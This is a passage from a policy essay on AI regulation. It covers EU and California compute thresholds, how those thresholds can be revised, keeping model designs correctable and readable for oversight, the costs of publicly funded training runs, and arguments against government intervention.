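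*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article on the news site Transformer, defends the filter on the simpler ground that the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most computation. If so, thresholds should still catch a new danger when it first appears, even if they miss models that catch up later with less computation. A new architecture would break this pattern only if its developer reached the frontier without using as much computation as other frontier models. That is less likely because developers have usually used efficiency gains to build more capable models rather than to shrink their training runs.

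### Who can change the thresholds

The EU law allows for changes in technology. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this by delegated act, a secondary rule that does not require a new law. Under Article 51(1)(b), it can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* shows that the Commission may also update the criteria for such designations.

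California's procedure is weaker. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

So far the Commission has been slow to use its powers. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on their companies. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*), and the official text of late July still set the threshold at 10^25. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note made the threshold review a priority for the year but postponed work on the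 criteria for systemic risk. Those criteria matter most for an efficient new design that falls below the threshold, because the Commission could regulate it as a systemic-risk model only by designating it as one.

Regulators also have reason to lower the threshold as algorithms improve and to raise it as the number of large models grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission, recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Heim, who also worked on the study, had defended thresholds a year earlier, but the study acknowledges that the link between pretraining computation and capability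 has weakened.

Erben and colleagues warn that each definition of what to count gives developers a reason to choose architectures that meet the rule's wording but not its purpose. To detect false reports, they also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported computation. This would also draw attention to architectures that really are more efficient, which is the case a threshold handles worst.

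These laws do not prescribe how to build a model, so they do not favour the transformer in the way that older nuclear licensing rules favoured light-water reactors. Their bigger weakness is that they could fail to cover a successor to the transformer.

### Collingridge's advice applied to model design

Collingridge wanted decision-makers to keep a technology correctable by maintaining several options, choosing those with short lead times and limiting the losses from wrong decisions.

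An AI design remains a viable option only if somebody maintains its kernels and training recipe and tests it against current transformers. Recurrent layers meet this condition because Alibaba, Moonshot and Nvidia use them in products. Weight-sparse transformers do not meet it, and a developer that had to adopt them quickly would get limited help from a published paper.

A break-even calculation partly answers Croy's objection that nobody can tell how much to spend on flexibility. Suppose maintaining a readable design costs $10 million a year and would save $2 billion in delays if developers had to switch to it. The spending is worthwhile if the annual chance of needing the design is above 0.5 per cent. People may disagree about the exact chance but still agree that it is higher than that.

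Developers replace models every year or so, but chips have much longer lead times. Chips based on new materials may take 10 to 20 years to develop, according to Hooker's 2020 essay on the hardware lottery. Collingridge's advice therefore favours readable designs that run on existing chips, and chips that can run several kinds of model.

A mistaken design choice does more damage when the developer cannot reverse it. A company that moved to hidden-state reasoning could keep its previous model in service and offer the new one to a few customers first. If overseers then found the new model too hard to monitor, the company could withdraw it and lose only the cost of the trial, not its whole business. If the company had published the weights, it could not withdraw the model this way, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

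### What public money could test

Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computation for a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. These estimates roughly indicate what public programmes can afford to test.

| Public measure | Known sum | What it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's cancelled machine learning grant | About $24 million | Three final runs at 10^25 operations, or a third of one at 10^26 |
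| Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer opened in 2025 | £225 million | One run at 10^25 in about 54 days, if a single project had the whole machine |
| CalCompute, a public computing cluster planned under SB 53 | None yet | Nothing until the legislature funds it |
| The US defence agency DARPA's chip research programme of 2018 | $1.5 billion | The development of about 19 to 50 chips, but not a factory |

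The figure for Isambard-AI assumes that its 5,448 chips run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy the machine for about 18 months, so it cannot test a design at frontier scale. But if its operators reserved 5 per cent of its time for neglected designs, researchers could carry out about 34 runs of 10^23 operations a year, each about the size of the largest run in Allen-Zhu's comparison.

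CalCompute is further from being useful. PolicyRisk reports that a consortium must deliver a plan by January 2027 and then dissolves, and that the University of California may accept private donations if it runs the cluster.

Academic groups may also be able to wait for prices to fall. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google shocked translation researchers in 2005 with a system trained on more data and computers than they could afford. In 2013 an academic group with modest hardware clearly won the main competition for translation into English, helped by an efficient software library, KenLM. If computation per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, as Heim and Koessler report for machine learning chips, a $70 million run will cost $7 million after about seven years, but by then developers will judge new designs at a much larger scale. The same history is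 also a reason for caution about small trials. Researchers had often improved translation systems by adding grammatical structure when data was scarce, but Google's system of that era never permanently adopted such methods.

Hardware needs the most money. Hooker argues that both public and private funding must be sustained, and doubts that even programmes as large as DARPA's are enough. A chip factory cost an estimated $7 billion in 2017, nearly five times DARPA's commitment. DARPA's programme covered microelectronics in general, so only some of the money could help unusual AI designs. A government could pay for a few prototype chips, but not for the manufacturing and software that would let them compete with Nvidia's.

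Portable software is much cheaper. Hooker recommends programming languages that work across chips, tools that tune code automatically, and better ways for researchers to see how their algorithms use hardware. A public programme a hundred times as large as the KernelGenBench study of kernel-writing agents would cost about $2 million in model fees, plus the salaries of experts to check the results. Officials would still not know from the software alone whether a design works at frontier scale, but every trial would cost less and they would not have to choose a design in advance.

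Public funding is therefore large enough for medium-sized trials but mostly too small for the final one, which may be the first to reveal a weakness like the one in MiniMax's hybrid. A government could require good results at 10^23 and 10^24 operations before sharing the cost of a larger run with developers, who would have the engineers and training software for it.

### The case against intervention

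Governments may support a worse design. In the 1980s, Japan funded its Fifth Generation project, and DARPA supported the Connection Machine, an American parallel computer whose maker went bankrupt after DARPA's funding ended. Hooker counts both among the machines built for logic programming. These projects broadened the range of hardware, but they followed the leading AI theory of their time. Officials who ask today's experts which alternatives to fund could repeat that mistake. Small grants to many groups and trials with agreed stopping points reduce the risk, but neither guarantees that the best idea is funded.

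Private investors already support some alternative designs, so public money could pay for work that would have happened anyway. This objection to public funding is strong for designs that promise cheaper or more capable models, but weaker for readable designs, whose safety benefits go largely to people other than the investor.

More seriously, a better design could make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that progress in hardware and software lowers the hardware cost of reaching a given capability, which weakens controls based on computation. If a new architecture needed a tenth of the computation, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^25. It would no longer meet California's definition, and the computation would cost $7 million instead of $70 million. A leading developer that kept its budget the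 same would gain about 11 months of progress, based on the trends used earlier for switching costs.

Funders could try to avoid this by supporting readability rather than efficiency, for example by comparing designs at a fixed level of ability well below the frontier. But the two are hard to separate, because developers are most likely to adopt a readable design if it is also efficient. For designs close to the transformer, a public programme would add little to the efficiency research that companies already do, so the extra danger is probably small. It could be much larger for an unfamiliar design that companies have ignored, and a funder would have to test the design to find out.
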